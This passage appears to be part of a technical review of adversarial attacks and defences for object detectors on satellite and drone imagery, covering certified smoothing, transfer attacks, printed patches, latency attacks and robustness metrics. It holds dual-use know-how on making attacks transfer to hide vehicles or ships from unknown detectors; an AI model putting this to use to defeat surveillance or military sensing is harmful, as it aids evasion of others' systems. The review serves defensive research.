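Certified methods prove that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a certain amount. Median smoothing, the form of randomized smoothing used in the street test, runs the detector on many noisy copies and takes the median of each output. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the total change to the image is at most e, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the median stays between two percentiles of the outputs for the clean image:

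$$\Phi(-e/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(e/\sigma)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a total change of 0.25 can move the median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile. Changing every colour value in a 14 by 10 pixel roof patch by 200 brightness levels gives a total change of about 16. The limits are then almost the 0th and 100th percentiles, so the guarantee is useless.

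ObjectSeeker, a certified defence against patches, runs the detector with different parts of the image masked. If one mask removes the patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can still find it. *ARMOR* notes that this protection fails with several patches or a large one. This is a serious limit in a car park where many cars could carry patches. DetectorGuard, another certified method, raises an alarm instead of correcting the boxes, which may be enough if an analyst can inspect the image.

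Running time varies widely among these methods. The autoencoder for drone images added only about 4% to processing time, which matters on an onboard computer. Diffusion purification at t = 100 needs 100 passes through a large network for every tile. A Gaofen-2 scene of 1,200 tiles would need 120,000 passes, which would take more than three hours at 0.1 seconds per pass. Median smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies would need 1.2 million passes through the detector. A defender could reserve the slower methods for a few important tiles, but an attack that hides every object in a tile might also keep that tile from being selected.

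## Attacks carried from one detector to another

The strongest attacks on cleaning defences are white-box, meaning they use the detector's own gradients. Someone who wants to hide a ship from another country's satellites can't compute those gradients, and usually can't find out which detector will process the images. They have to rely on a transfer attack, which is computed on another detector (the source model) in the hope that it also fools the deployed one (the target). Keeping a detector secret gives little protection if such attacks often transfer. If they rarely do, poor white-box scores matter mainly for leaked or open-source detectors.

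This attacker also gets no feedback. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack computed on two source models fooled a RetinaNet detector 27% of the time. The success rate rose to 81% when the attacker could submit altered images and adjust the attack based on the results, using about 8.5 submissions per image. A commercial detection service might allow such trial and error, but a military satellite operator would not.

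### Making an attack transfer

An attack that fits its source model too closely transfers poorly to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked classifiers of everyday photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 as the source. An attack with ten small steps fooled the source on 99.6% of images but another network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. An attack with one large step fooled the source on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%.

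Attackers have five main ways to improve transfer:

- Momentum adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one, which keeps the attack moving in a consistent direction.
- Translation averaging smooths the gradient, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image.
- Input variation computes gradients on altered copies of the image, such as flipped or recoloured ones, or ones with local regions mixed, as in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025).
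- Using several source models favours changes that fool all of them.
- Attacks on shared features disturb the backbone's features instead of the final boxes and classes, as *FFA* does.

Momentum replaces the gradient in PGD with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\|_1}$$

μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and the division gives every step's gradient the same overall size. In the classifier experiment, momentum raised the attack success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 15.7% to 28.1% on a Swin Transformer.

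The way an attacker combines source models also matters. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes patches computed on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 and tested on those two models and six other detectors. The paper's method of combining the two models did 20% better on average than combining their losses in the usual way. That average includes the two source models, so it doesn't isolate the gain on the other six detectors.

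### Transfer between YOLO models

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdvYOLO*, attacked seven YOLO detectors from five generations, trained on overhead images. They measured attack success as the share of mAP that the detector loses:

$$ASR = 1 - \frac{mAP_{attacked}}{mAP_{clean}}$$

The attack transfer rate (ATR) is the relative drop in mAP, averaged over all the tested detectors except the source. For example, if attacks lower the targets' mAP from 80 to 26 on average, the rate is about 67.5%. This does not mean that 67.5% of objects go undetected.

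A plain iterative attack with a budget of 20/255 cut the detectors' mAP by about 99% when it was made on the target detector itself, but by less than 25% when it was made on another YOLO model. Attacks made on older models with preset anchor boxes also transferred poorly, even between two versions of YOLOv5s with different heads.

AdvYOLO is a source model built to improve transfer between detectors. It runs the convolution blocks of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 side by side and merges their outputs. The attack compares all candidate boxes, including those that non-maximum suppression (NMS) would delete, with the true boxes, and uses momentum and translation averaging. The transfer rate was 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10 and 90.71% on HRSC2016.

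Dai and colleagues do not explain the difference between the datasets. The difference may arise because their HRSC2016 labels distinguish five types of ship, which are easier to confuse with one another than NWPU VHR-10 classes such as aircraft and storage tanks. The NWPU VHR-10 result is also less certain because the test set has only 160 images.

These rates probably overstate the risk to an unknown detector. All seven targets are YOLO models, and five belong to the three YOLO generations whose blocks AdvYOLO combines. The perturbation budget of 20/255 is also large. On NWPU VHR-10, halving it to 10/255 lowered the transfer rate to 37.80%, and raising it to 30/255 increased the rate to 82.40%.

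The combined source model transferred no better than an ordinary combination of three YOLO models, and their transfer rates differed by less than one percentage point. It was faster, however, taking 0.64 seconds per image, about 14.5% less than the alternatives. Varying the momentum setting μ from 0.1 to 1 changed the transfer rate by less than half a percentage point, but the team did not test the attack without momentum.

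### Backbones and heads

Li and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between adversarially trained detectors on COCO, with perturbations of up to 4/255. They combined three detection heads with two robust backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. The table gives the results for DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Source of the attack | AP50 of DN-DETR |
|---|---|
| No attack | 49.1 |
| DN-DETR itself (white-box classification attack) | 27.7 |
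| The other two heads on ResNet-50 | 33.9 and 34.0 |
| The three heads on ConvNeXt-T | 35.3 to 35.9 |

Attacks transferred better between heads on the same backbone than between different backbones, and the other ResNet-50 detectors showed the same pattern. But the gap was only 1.3 to 2.0 points. When the transferred attacks also targeted the classification loss, they did about 71% as much damage as white-box attacks if the backbone was the same, and 62% to 64% as much if it was different. A different backbone therefore gave this detector little extra protection.

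Other experiments give mixed results on how much the backbone matters. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* concludes that attacks do not necessarily transfer better when the source model has the same backbone as the target. In the change-detection experiments of Yu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the source model and 4.43% of the time on others. Transfer was better between two models with the same type of encoder, the part that extracts features, but the success rates were still only 26.59% in one direction and 12.76% in the other.

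The results may disagree partly because "the same backbone" meant different things in the two experiments. Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 detectors all started from the same robust weights, and a low learning rate kept them close to those weights. Dai and colleagues trained their YOLO models independently, so two versions of YOLOv5s could share a design but have quite different weights. This would explain why attacks transferred between heads in one experiment and not in the other. No one appears to have tested this explanation by training the same detector from two different sets of weights.

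How well an attack transfers can depend as much on the attack method as on the pair of models. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that attacks computed on YOLOv8x with PASCAL VOC photographs succeeded on Faster R-CNN 80.44% of the time and on RetinaNet 84.37% of the time, while the older DAG attack had a success rate of only 16.23%. A low transfer rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from others.

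### Printed patches on model aircraft

Mei and colleagues tested printed patches against 20 detectors trained on DOTA, using Lian and colleagues' set-up of 18 model aircraft. They computed a patch on each detector and tried it on all the others. The table gives average detection confidence for patches placed on the aircraft. The last two columns cover the patches computed on the other 19 detectors.

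| Target | No patch | Patch computed on the target | Average for other patches | Range for other patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | – | 0.14 | 0.000–0.315 |
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.49 | 0.204–0.754 |
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.603 | 0.69 | 0.327–0.892 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.80 | 0.509–0.931 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.75 | 0.652–0.815 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.96 | 0.915–0.993 |

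The choice of target detector mattered far more than the choice of source detector. Average confidence ranged from 0.14 to 0.96 depending on the target, but only from 0.57 to 0.77 depending on the source. Almost any patch defeated YOLOv2, so covering part of the aircraft may have been enough. The experiment did not include an unoptimised patch, which would have tested this.

Computing patches on a similar design did not help the attacker in this test. Patches from the four smaller versions of YOLOv5 left YOLOv5x with an average confidence of 0.85, the same as patches from all 19 sources together. YOLOv2 was one of the better sources, and its patches left the other detectors with an average confidence of 0.61, although Mei and colleagues suggest that patches computed on such a weak detector capture too little to fool stronger ones. The best source was Swin Transformer, which was also the hardest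 target.

Printed backgrounds transferred much better than patches. One computed on YOLOv5n hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors.

### Different data, resolution, sensor and platform

Most of these experiments change only the detector's architecture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) also distinguishes transfer between tasks and between models with different training data. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) adds transfer between input resolutions, the sizes to which detectors rescale images. For overhead images, the ground sampling distance, the sensor and the platform can also differ.

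*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which attacks transferred better between detectors that shared more training images. On overhead images, ARMOR's transferred patch damaged the plainly fine-tuned detector almost as much as a patch computed with full knowledge of that detector. New training images alone therefore gave little protection, though both detectors started from the same weights.

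Ground sampling distance limits which patterns can transfer. The pixel calculation by Shrestha and colleagues implies that a pattern designed for drone images would lose its fine detail in a satellite image. A pattern designed for satellite images could physically transfer to drone images, since a stripe 0.6 metres wide covers two pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel and 20 at 0.03. But drone images also show windows, wheels and shadows that satellite images do not, and the pattern was not designed to hide them.

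No published experiment appears to test an attack computed on satellite images against a drone's detector, or the reverse. The closest result is from Hartnett and colleagues, whose digital patch stopped working when it was made slightly smaller. Researchers could run a first test without a flight. They could compute a patch on drone images at 0.03 metres per pixel, downsample the patched images to 0.1 and 0.3 metres per pixel, and run detectors trained at each resolution on them, using an unoptimised patch for comparison.

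Changing the sensor raises different problems, because cameras differ in sharpness and in how they record colour. A pattern that depends on ink colours should have almost no effect on a radar image. None of the experiments above changed only the sensor. Mei and colleagues computed their patches on overhead images from a dataset called RSOD, attacked detectors trained on DOTA, and photographed tabletop models. They changed the data, camera and viewing distance together, so the results cannot show which change weakened the patches.

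### Robust models as source models

Attacks computed on an adversarially trained model can transfer better to other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 classifier architectures on adversarial examples and compared them with ordinary versions. To test transfer, they computed attacks on four small architectures and used them against eight larger ones, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so lower values mean better transfer.

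| Source | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Building the attacks on a robust source model instead of an ordinary one lowered the accuracy of robust targets by another 35 points, but that of ordinary targets by only 6. The finding therefore matters most to defenders who have trained a robust model. Most overhead detectors have no adversarial training, and for them this experiment suggests a much smaller increase in risk.

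Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to robust models relying less on fine texture. On a photograph of an ostrich, for example, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs. A perturbation that disrupts an object's shape could plausibly fool many models, because they all need that shape. Such examples illustrate this explanation but do not test it.

The test budget of 16/255 was also eight times the 2/255 used in training. Even at 5/255, the robust ResNet-50 kept only 8% accuracy under a direct attack. The advantage of robust sources might be smaller at budgets that robust models can withstand.

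No one appears to have checked this finding on object detectors. Li and colleagues' results fit it, because attacks kept most of their strength when carried between robust detectors. However, the study did not compare these with attacks computed on ordinary detectors. A direct test would use the same method to compute attacks on an ordinary and a robust version of one detector, then try both attacks on a third detector. The result matters for the robust-backbone recipe, because an attacker could build a source model from the same public weights.

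### Using several detectors as a defence

A defender can run several different detectors and compare their results. Suppose an attack has a 25% chance of hiding a ship from each of three detectors. It hides the ship from all three only 1.6% of the time if the failures are independent, but 25% of the time if the detectors always fail together, the same as with a single detector.

The rule for combining the detectors' results also matters. Accepting a box from any detector makes hiding an object hardest, but it also keeps every detector's false alarms. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces false alarms, but the attack then needs to fool only two detectors, which happens 16% of the time if failures are independent.

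Real detectors are unlikely to fail independently, because many share training data and public backbones. For example, all seven oriented detectors in the *FFA* experiments use ResNet-50 backbones. Changing only the head is therefore a poor way to add diversity. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on combining models mainly varied the heads, and they suggest varying the backbones too. However, attacks can still transfer between different backbones. In their results, attacks from ConvNeXt-T removed at least 13 points from DN-DETR on ResNet-50.

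Adversarial training may make attacks transfer more easily between models if it leads them to rely on the same features. Defenders also have few public robust backbones to choose from. They could pair a detector pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on overhead images, or combine a convolutional backbone with a transformer. In Mei and colleagues' tests of scene classifiers, attacks transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

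An attacker can respond to a combination of detectors by crafting the attack on a varied set of source models. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* found that this improves transfer significantly. It also found no correlation between detectors' white-box and black-box robustness, so a defender cannot choose a good combination from white-box scores alone. A more useful test would craft attacks on each detector in turn and on a varied set of outside models, then count how often one altered image hides the same object from every detector in the combination.

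## Small real-time detectors on drones

Running several detectors on every frame multiplies the computation, and a drone has limited computing power. Its computer has to be light and shares a battery with the motors, and at 30 frames per second it has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Small detectors can meet these limits, but most of the robust detectors described so far are much larger.

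### What a drone's computer can run

Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring*, timed three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer module for robots and drones. They used VisDrone images resized to 640 by 640 pixels and limited the module's power to between 10 and 40 watts. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on clean images.

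| Detector | mAP | Time per frame at 10 W | Time per frame at 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (nano) | 37.6 | 22.9 ms | 10.7 ms |
| YOLO11s (small) | 41.6 | 40.8 ms | 15.9 ms |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 46.3 | 86.6 ms | 33.9 ms |

At 10 watts, only the nano model reaches 30 frames per second. The medium model narrowly misses that rate even at 40 watts, although it needs only 5.2 ms per frame on the server graphics card that Ye and Kyrkou also tested. Speeds measured on server cards are therefore poor predictors of what a drone can run.

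Resizing also loses detail. A car of 54 by 21 pixels in a frame 1,280 pixels wide shrinks to about 27 by 11 pixels when the frame is resized to half that width. Cutting the frame into tiles keeps the detail, and Ye and Kyrkou cite AP gains of up to 14.5% from this on aerial images. But a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs at least six tiles, so the detector has to run at least six times per frame.

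Engineers save memory and time by quantising the detector, which means storing its numbers less precisely. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) describes the usual conversion from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers without retraining. This would shrink YOLOv3's 60 million parameters from about 240 megabytes to 60. But some operations convert badly. According to *YOLO26* (2026), a step that YOLOv8 and several later versions use to place boxes often becomes the main bottleneck on integer hardware such as drone processors. Even so, *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports 18 to 20 ms per frame for an 8-bit YOLOv8n on a Jetson Xavier NX.

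### Model size and robustness

Adversarial examples helped large detectors more than small ones when Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of EfficientDet with Det-AdvProp. The smallest, D0, has fewer than 4 million parameters. The table shows the change in COCO mAP when all six were trained on the same kind of attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Test images | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
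| Clean | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Corrupted by noise, blur or weather | +0.7 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +2.3 |

A gentler attack, which pushes predictions towards random wrong labels, raised the three small models' clean scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Doubling its budget lowered D0's score from 34.7 to 34.2 but raised D5's from 51.5 to 51.7. Small models may lack the capacity to fit both clean and strongly altered images. These experiments measured tolerance of natural corruption, so they are only indirect evidence that this explanation applies to deliberate attacks.

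In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three YOLO models with MTD, which picks the more damaging of a classification and a box attack. On PASCAL VOC, the weakest model, YOLOv3t, lost 31% of its clean mAP, compared with 21% for YOLOv5s and 17% for YOLOv8s. YOLOv3t also lost the largest share on the other two datasets. The models differ in design as well as capacity, so capacity may not be the only reason.

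Moving computation from the heads to the backbone can make a detector more robust without slowing it down. Li and colleagues added three blocks to the robust ConvNeXt-T backbone and made the heads smaller, cutting the channels in the Faster R-CNN and FCOS heads from 256 to 192 and the encoder layers in DN-DETR from six to three. The table shows each value before and after the change, with AP50 on COCO and a budget of 4/255 for the classification attack.

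| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Frames per second | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 45.3 → 38.5 | 25.4 → 25.6 | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 |
| FCOS | 35.8 → 36.0 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| DN-DETR | 47.8 → 47.2 | 20.0 → 20.1 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

The new detectors' accuracy gains under attack are small and close to their gains on clean images, so the attack still removes about the same share of their accuracy. Each frame takes about 39 ms or more even on an NVIDIA 3090, a desktop card. The same idea might help a small YOLO model, but its enlarged backbone would first need adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, as the enlarged ConvNeXt-T did.

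A detector's speed has to be timed because its operation count does not reliably predict it. The original DN-DETR needs about half as many operations per image as Faster R-CNN but processes fewer frames per second.

### A nano detector against a transferred patch

*ARMOR*, which trains on random patches and blackened backgrounds, has also been tried on YOLOv11n (also called YOLO11n). YOLOv11n has about 3 million parameters and takes up 5 megabytes, while YOLOv3 has over 60 million parameters and takes up 241 megabytes. The team computed the transferred patch on YOLOv3. The table gives average confidence and its standard deviation.

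| Training of YOLOv11n | Clean | Transferred patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.12 ± 0.26 | 0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.66 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.15 |
| ARMOR | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.68 ± 0.13 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, about 37% of patched cars would score below the 0.5 cut-off with ordinary fine-tuning and 8% with ARMOR. Without a patch, the shares would be about 7% and 20%, because ARMOR's clean scores vary more. ARMOR may therefore miss more unpatched cars despite its slightly higher average score on them.

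The attack was also weak against the fine-tuned nano model, where the transferred patch lowered confidence by only 0.11, compared with 0.60 for a fine-tuned YOLOv3. The paper reports no attack on YOLOv11n designed with knowledge of the defence, so the model's resistance to one is unknown.

An attacker can compute a patch on a much larger detector than the drone can run. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* compares 280 patches on 28 detectors, using photographs of people taken from the ground. Patches computed on larger models transferred better than those from smaller ones.

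### Quantised, pruned and distilled detectors

Rounding to 8 bits does not stop a strong adversarial patch because the steps are too fine. If a layer's values range from 0 to 6, 8-bit storage divides that range into steps of about 0.024. A patch that shifts a value by 1 moves it by more than 40 steps, and rounding hardly changes that. Rounding might erase a faint perturbation that shifts a value by 0.01, or enlarge it to a full step.

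*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) concludes that quantisation does not effectively disrupt adversarial patches, and *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) finds that patches still transfer well between quantised networks. Neither conclusion is specific to overhead detectors.

Rounding, like image cleaning, can hide the gradients from an attack. Testers should therefore compute the attack on the full-precision version and run it on the converted one. They should also repeat the robustness test after conversion, since rounding could weaken a defence that depends on small differences between features.

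Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to a network's output. If engineers choose these weights using only clean images, they may delete some that matter mainly under attack. Distillation trains a small detector to imitate a large one, and has a similar weakness if it uses only clean images. A robust version would train the small detector to imitate a large, adversarially trained detector on both clean and attacked images. None of the experiments described here tests either technique, so their effect on overhead detectors is uncertain.

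### Flooding the detector with boxes

A latency attack is an attempt to make a detector too slow to be useful. The usual target is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which compares candidate boxes in pairs, so its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes when there are many.

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked COCO photographs by raising the confidence of as many candidates as possible. The attack increased the median time for YOLOv5s on a Jetson NX from 16.4 to 217.8 ms, and most attacked images left more than 20,000 candidates for NMS to process. The table gives average times for YOLOv5s when every image is attacked.

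| Hardware | Type | Normal | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | edge | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| NVIDIA 1080 Ti | desktop | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| NVIDIA A10 | server | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| NVIDIA A100 | server | 16 ms | 54 ms |

The attack reduced the Jetson's frame rate from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. At the lower rate, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 3.5 metres between processed frames. The attack also reduced detection accuracy almost to zero, so an operator would probably notice something was wrong.

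The simplest defence is to limit the number of candidates. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, stress that the limit must apply before NMS, the slow step. Limiting only the final boxes would be too late, because NMS would already have processed all the candidates.

The Jetson times suggest a rough limit on the number of candidates. About 24,000 candidates added 201 ms. If the added time grows with the square of the number of candidates, YOLOv5s could process about 7,000 in the 17 ms it has left in each frame. Unaltered images in the experiment had roughly ten candidates for each final box. At that rate, a typical VisDrone image with 54 objects would produce about 540 candidates, but the DOTA image with 1,900 objects could produce 19,000 without any attack. A limit of 7,000 would therefore suit most drone images but could fail in the most crowded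 ones.

Wang and colleagues instead train the detector to produce fewer false candidates. Their method, Underload, first measures what the hardware can handle and requires

$$T_{backbone} + \alpha\frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta\frac{|C|}{B} < T$$

where T is the time per frame, T_backbone the time for the network itself and |C| the number of candidates. S is the speed of the IoU comparisons, B is the rate of data transfer between the graphics processor and the main processor, and α and β are constants. Solving this for |C| gives the largest safe number. The solution printed in the paper has a sign error that would make the limit fall as the available time grows.

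Underload raises the objectness loss with a budget of only 1/255. It concentrates on the background, where false boxes are easiest to create, and gradually spreads the perturbation onto objects until the number of candidates is low enough. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for YOLOv5s. BDD consists of street scenes with many small objects.

| Dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked by *Overload* | Underload, clean | Underload, attacked by *Overload* |
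|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 73.3 | 4.5 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| BDD | 50.7 | 4.7 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

In a test on VOC images with a Jetson Orin NX, Underload brought the frame rate back up from 13 to 43 per second. BDD is a better guide to drone images because its objects are small, and on BDD Underload lowered the clean score by almost a third. Its focus on the background hardly reduced that loss. MTD scored 34.0 on clean BDD images and 24.5 under attack, close to Underload's scores, but on clean VOC images Underload scored 11 points higher than MTD.

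These latency attacks change the whole image, which is difficult for an attacker on the ground when the detector runs on board the drone. *SlowPerception* (2024), which studies self-driving cars, reports that earlier latency attacks caused no significant delay in the physical world. To cause one, a patch would have to be extremely large or very close to the camera, unlike a printed sheet on a roof seen from 60 metres up.

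### Combining video frames

Video gives a drone several chances to find a car. If a patch hid the car in 80% of frames, independently, it would hide it in all 30 frames of a one-second clip only about 0.1% of the time. But successive frames from a hovering drone are nearly identical, so the real figure could be close to 80%.

A tracker, which links boxes between frames, can also use weak detections. Ye and Kyrkou describe ByteTrack, which first matches confident boxes to known objects and then uses less confident ones to fill gaps. The two patched cars in Du and colleagues' car park still scored above 0.3, so a tracker that accepts scores above 0.25 could keep following them if it had already found them. It might never start tracking them if the patch was there from the beginning. The outdoor trials with cars scored each frame separately, so they do not measure how much tracking would help.

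Latency attacks can also target the tracker. Some newer detectors work without NMS, and *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin with driving video. False boxes slowed the trackers but not the detectors. With ByteTrack and a perturbation budget of 8/255, total processing time rose by between 9% and 47%, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. At 32/255, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines. Another tracker, OC-SORT, missed all of them.

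Limiting the number of boxes passed to the tracker largely restored the speed, but it also discarded some real detections. On a drone, the tracker may also need to correct for the camera's movement. In these tests, that correction took so long that BoT-SORT, a tracker that uses it, missed some deadlines even when the limit on boxes was low.

### What fits into 33 milliseconds

The next table estimates how long several defences would take with YOLO11n on the Orin NX, based on Ye and Kyrkou's timings. It assumes runs happen one after another and one pass of a diffusion model takes as long as one pass of the detector, which understates the time diffusion would take. Image preparation and tracking would add to these times.

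| Defence | At 10 W | At 40 W |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ARMOR or Underload | 23 ms | 11 ms |
| Autoencoder that cleans the image (4% extra) | 24 ms | 11 ms |
| Two detectors | 46 ms | 21 ms |
| Six tiles | 137 ms | 64 ms |
| Diffusion purification, 100 passes | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Median smoothing, 1,000 copies | 23 s | 11 s |

Defences that act only during training fit at either power level, because they don't change the finished detector's structure. A second detector fits only at the higher power level and leaves about 12 ms for everything else.

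Some missions need fewer than 30 frames per second. A drone that counts parked cars could process one frame per second and run all six tiles even at 10 watts. A ground station could run slower defences on selected frames, but sending them by radio risks interception.

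## How robustness is measured

Robustness scores do not mean the same thing in every paper. Studies of overhead detectors mainly use the five scores below, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another under the same attack.

| Score | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| mAP under attack | mAP on the altered images | the kind of error, and whether objects score above the cut-off |
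| Attack success rate | successful attacks divided by attempts | damage that falls short of the definition of success |
| Transfer rate | relative loss of mAP, averaged over all detectors except the source | differences between those detectors |
| Objectness reduction | relative drop in the average objectness score | the starting score, and so whether the object is still reported |
| Mean confidence | average score for the labelled objects | variation between objects, and all false alarms |

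### Lost accuracy without lost boxes

An attack can sharply lower a detector's mAP without removing most of its boxes. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 COCO photographs. The mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, yet the detector still produced 71% as many boxes as before. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector with a similar head, lost 99.6% of its boxes. An alarm triggered by a sudden drop in detections would probably catch the attack on YOLOv3-tiny but not the one on EMS-YOLO.

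Kang and Baek subtract the percentage of boxes lost from the percentage of mAP lost, which gives 63.0 for EMS-YOLO (92.0 − 29.0) and −3.7 for YOLOv3-tiny (95.9 − 99.6). Of the four pulse-based detectors they tested, only EMS-YOLO lost most of its mAP while keeping most of its boxes, and a stronger attack with 100 steps removed 89% of those boxes as well. The case may be unusual, but counting boxes is easy and would reveal it.

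*BadDet+* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger during training. One such attack left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 3.75 out of 100, although only 44% of the targeted objects disappeared. On another detector, DINO, the mAP was 0.19 and 98% of the targeted objects disappeared.

### What counts as a success

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of altered images that it mislabels. A detector makes many predictions per image, so each paper has to define success. *DETOUR* (2026), also on backdoor attacks, measures success per image. An attack meant to hide all objects succeeds only if the detector finds none of them, while an attack meant to invent objects succeeds if the detector produces a single false box.

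If an attack hides 45 of the 50 cars in a tile, its success rate is 90% counted by car but 0% under *DETOUR*'s rule, which requires an attack to hide everything. The relative loss of mAP, which Dai and colleagues use, could give a third figure. Counting whole images makes sense for a tile with one ship but is not very informative for a car park.

An attack's measured success also depends on which objects are counted. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 cars in clean images and 30 of those under attack. The attack has hidden half of the cars the detector had found, but the user now misses 70% of all cars. Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles found without the attack, which isolates its effect, but a user also needs to know the share of all vehicles missed.

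An average over several detectors can hide the complete failure of one. If four detectors each lose 10% of their mAP to a transferred attack and a fifth loses all of it, the transfer rate is 28%, the same as if all five had lost 28%.

Averages over several attacks have the same problem. In Zheng's benchmark of patch defences, which uses photographs of people and eleven detectors, the average AP50 for people was almost equal with NutNet, which uses a generative model to find patches, and PAD (76.5 and 76.1). In the worst combination of detector and patch, NutNet scored 55.8 and PAD 41.0. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped more attacks, so measuring how accurately a defence finds patches is a poor substitute for measuring how accurately the detector finds objects.

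### Confidence scores

Confidence scores vary between detectors. On the same 18 model aircraft without patches, Mei and colleagues recorded an average confidence of 0.710 for a detector called ATSS and 0.999 for Cascade R-CNN. A drop of 0.3 would put ATSS below a typical cut-off of 0.45 and leave Cascade R-CNN far above it.

An average also doesn't show how many objects the detector misses. If ten cars each score 0.6, the detector finds all ten at a cut-off of 0.5. If six cars score 1 and four score 0, the average is still 0.6, but the detector misses four.

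### When AP and confidence disagree

In *ARMOR*'s side-street experiments, AP and mean confidence rank two detectors in opposite order. Under the defence-aware patch, the detector fine-tuned with simulated weather had an AP of 0.95 and a mean confidence of 0.14. The detector trained with both simulated weather and random patches, and then on blackened backgrounds, had an AP of 0.30 and a mean confidence of 0.59.

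AP depends only on the order of the scores, while mean confidence ignores everything except the labelled cars. An invented example with four cars shows how each pattern can arise:

| Scores of the cars | Background boxes | Mean confidence | AP | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 | all below 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.00 | no cars found, no false alarms |
| 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.41 | two ranked just above each car | 0.59 | 0.33 | three cars found, six to eight false alarms |

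In *ARMOR*'s results, the weather-trained detector's scores had a standard deviation of 0.14. If they followed a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the patched cars would reach 0.5, so a user would see almost none of them despite the AP of 0.95. The detector trained on blackened backgrounds would find about 64% of the cars, but with so many false alarms that the correct detections would be hard to pick out.

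Lowering the confidence cut-off could restore the weather-trained detector's performance, but the operator has to choose the cut-off before knowing about an attack, and the same value has to work on ordinary images. AP does not measure whether a single value works in both cases, because it is calculated over a range of cut-offs.

A user therefore needs the share of objects found and the number of false alarms per square kilometre, both measured at a cut-off chosen in advance on clean images. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) comes close to this for radar images. Besides mAP, it reports that its attack made the detector miss 41.3% of objects and produce 1.02 false alarms per image.

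False alarms per image are hard to compare because images cover areas of different sizes. One false alarm per tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 11 per square kilometre at a ground sampling distance of 0.3 metres, but about 2 at 0.72 metres. If a paper gives neither of the recommended scores, AP and mean confidence together are much more informative than either alone.

### Benchmarks of adversarial patches

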